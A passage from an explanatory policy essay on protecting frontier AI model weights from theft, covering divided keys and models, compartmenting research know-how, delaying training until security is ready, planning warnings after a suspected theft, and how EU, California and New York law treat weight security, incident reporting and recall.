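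Organisations already guard valuable keys in similar ways. The body that runs the internet's domain name system brings together several trusted people from different countries whenever it uses the system's master key. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its weights.

Dividing the key protects weights in storage or in transit, but it does little for a model in use, since the machine that answers requests needs the whole key and holds all the weights. A company could also divide the model itself. A neural network works through its layers in order, so one site could run the first half and send its intermediate results to another site that runs the second. A thief who stole the weights from one site would have half a model, which is of little use without the rest. But the sites would have to exchange data for every token, making the service slower and more expensive.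 Cryptographic methods can also compute on divided data without putting it together, but they remain far too slow for a frontier model.

All such arrangements depend on the parts being protected independently. If the same faulty program guards both halves of the model, one intrusion is enough to steal the whole model, and the company pays for a second site without gaining any security.

Knowledge is harder to divide than files. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of the methods and know-how behind AI systems, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend compartments in which people learn only what their work requires, but note that some insights can be picked up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Strong compartments would require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, all of which make ordinary research harder.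 They would still help somewhat after the weights were stolen, because a thief who had the model but not the methods behind it would find it harder to build the next one.

### Waiting until security is good enough

A company can't lose weights it hasn't trained, so it could put off training a dangerous model until it can store the model securely. Alternatively, it could train the model and restrict its use within the company.

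Suppose a company's current security leaves a 3% chance each month that somebody steals the weights, and a new facility will be ready in six months. If the company trains the model now and uses it in the meantime, the chance of a theft before the facility opens is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. If it waits to train the model until the facility opens, that chance is zero. These figures are invented. A real company would not know its monthly risk and could easily assume a low one.

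The draft SL5 standard also aims for a delay of six months, assuming the company has ordered the buildings and chips in advance. A company that hasn't would wait for years.

How much a company gains or loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do. If a competitor four months behind carries on, it will have a similar model before the careful company starts training. If the competitor's security is no better, a thief can steal that model instead, and the delay will not have made theft less likely. The careful company may also lose the customers and revenue that would have paid for the new facility. Waiting does more good if the company has a long lead, if its model would have a dangerous ability that the others lack, or if its rivals agree to wait too and can check that everyone does.

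A shorter delay, for only part of the model, might be enough. With modules like those of Roland and colleagues, a company could train and sell the general model now and add the virology or hacking module once it can store that module safely. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model, and hacking ability may be hard to separate from ordinary programming skill.

### Plans to make before a theft

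RAND's 2024 study of weight security did not cover how to deal with the harm after a theft, and its 2026 study of insights is also mainly about preventing loss. Work on open-weight models comes closer to addressing that harm because it assumes the developer has no control over the copies.

Tse and colleagues went through an existing framework for managing AI risks, marked each measure that relies on the developer's control of the model, and looked for a substitute. A company with private weights could do the same with its own safety plan. If its plan for a dangerous hacking ability consists of filters and account checks, every measure relies on the company's control, and the company needs to add one that protects the potential targets directly. Tse and colleagues also count society's resilience as one of four factors that determine how much harm a model is likely to do.

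Early warning to defenders can still work after a theft because it doesn't require access to the stolen copy. The restricted release of Mythos Preview gave software makers this kind of warning. The equivalent in biology might be an agreement under which DNA synthesis companies screen orders more strictly after a warning. Defenders have little time to make repairs, and most of it may pass before the theft is detected, so the contacts, secure channels and legal permissions must be in place beforehand.

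The hardest decision is likely to come when the evidence is weak. Suppose a company finds an intruder's program on a network device but can't tell whether any weights left the building. Let *p* be the probability that they did, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *B* the harm that a prompt warning would prevent if the theft was real. A warning is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a false alarm costs $20 million and a timely warning would prevent $1 billion of damage, the company should give the warning once the probability *p* that the alarm is real exceeds about 2%. But most of the cost of a false alarm falls on the company, through its share price and reputation, while most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people. A company that waits until it suspects a theft to decide, under pressure from lawyers and investors, will be tempted to hold out for proof. It could instead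 agree on a threshold in advance with its government or a trusted outside body, and let that body see the evidence.

The company can test such a plan with exercises. In one, staff learn from a public website that the weights are out. In another, they get an ambiguous alert and logs that go back only 90 days. The second is more useful practice for theft by a state, because staff have to decide whom to tell and what to withhold. A public account of the model's worst fault could also help the thief, so the company might first give details privately to those who can repair something, then publish a general warning, and release the rest after an agreed period. Software companies already handle newly found flaws this way. A stolen model may have no repair to wait for, so the plan also needs a date on which the company will publish the full account even if nothing has been repaired.

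### What the law requires, and of whom

The European Union and California already place duties on developers of the most powerful models. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | A published framework that covers how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" | A published framework, largely on California's pattern |
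| Reporting a theft | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | Within 15 days, if the theft "results in death or bodily injury" | Within 72 hours, for incidents defined much as in California |
| Shutdown or recall | The European Commission may ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" | No general power | No general power |

Only the EU imposes a real duty to reach a given standard of security, though the meaning of "adequate" is open to much dispute. California requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that sets out its approach, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

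The reporting rules have a serious gap. California requires a report of the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone is killed or injured. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was stricter and listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release" of weights as reportable if they increased the risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the law close to California's. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious security breach, including the removal of weights. The Code is voluntary, as Özcan and colleagues point out. It also acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor once weights are public, and emphasizes precautions before release.

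The Code exempts a company from its security commitments for a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This follows the logic of marginal risk, since stealing such a model gives a thief little that they couldn't download. But a model that is less capable overall can still have a dangerous ability that the downloadable one lacks.

The Commission can request a recall only from the provider, the company that put the model on the market, and that company cannot recall a stolen copy. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, had the same limit. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the definition covered only models that the developer controlled. The governor vetoed the bill, but even if he had signed it, the shutdown requirement would not have covered a thief's copy.

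Someone who holds a stolen or leaked copy mostly escapes these laws because of how the laws define a developer. California's law applies to someone who trained a frontier model with an enormous amount of computing power, which a thief has not done. The EU's AI Act reaches somewhat further. Someone who builds a product on a stolen model and sells it in Europe becomes the provider of an AI system, and national authorities can order that product off the market if it is dangerous. The Act does not cover systems that a government uses only for military or national security purposes, so the authorities have no such power over them.

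Older laws bind a copy-holder more directly. Breaking into a computer is a crime in the EU and the United States, and taking trade secrets often is too. In extraordinary circumstances, a US federal court can also order property seized without first telling its owner, to prevent "the propagation or dissemination of the trade secret". This comes closer to a legal recall than anything in the new AI laws. But the developer has to know who has the weights and convince a judge that an ordinary order would fail, and the seizure has to happen before the copy-holder makes another copy. If the copy-holder is a foreign government, the court has no practical way to carry out the seizure.
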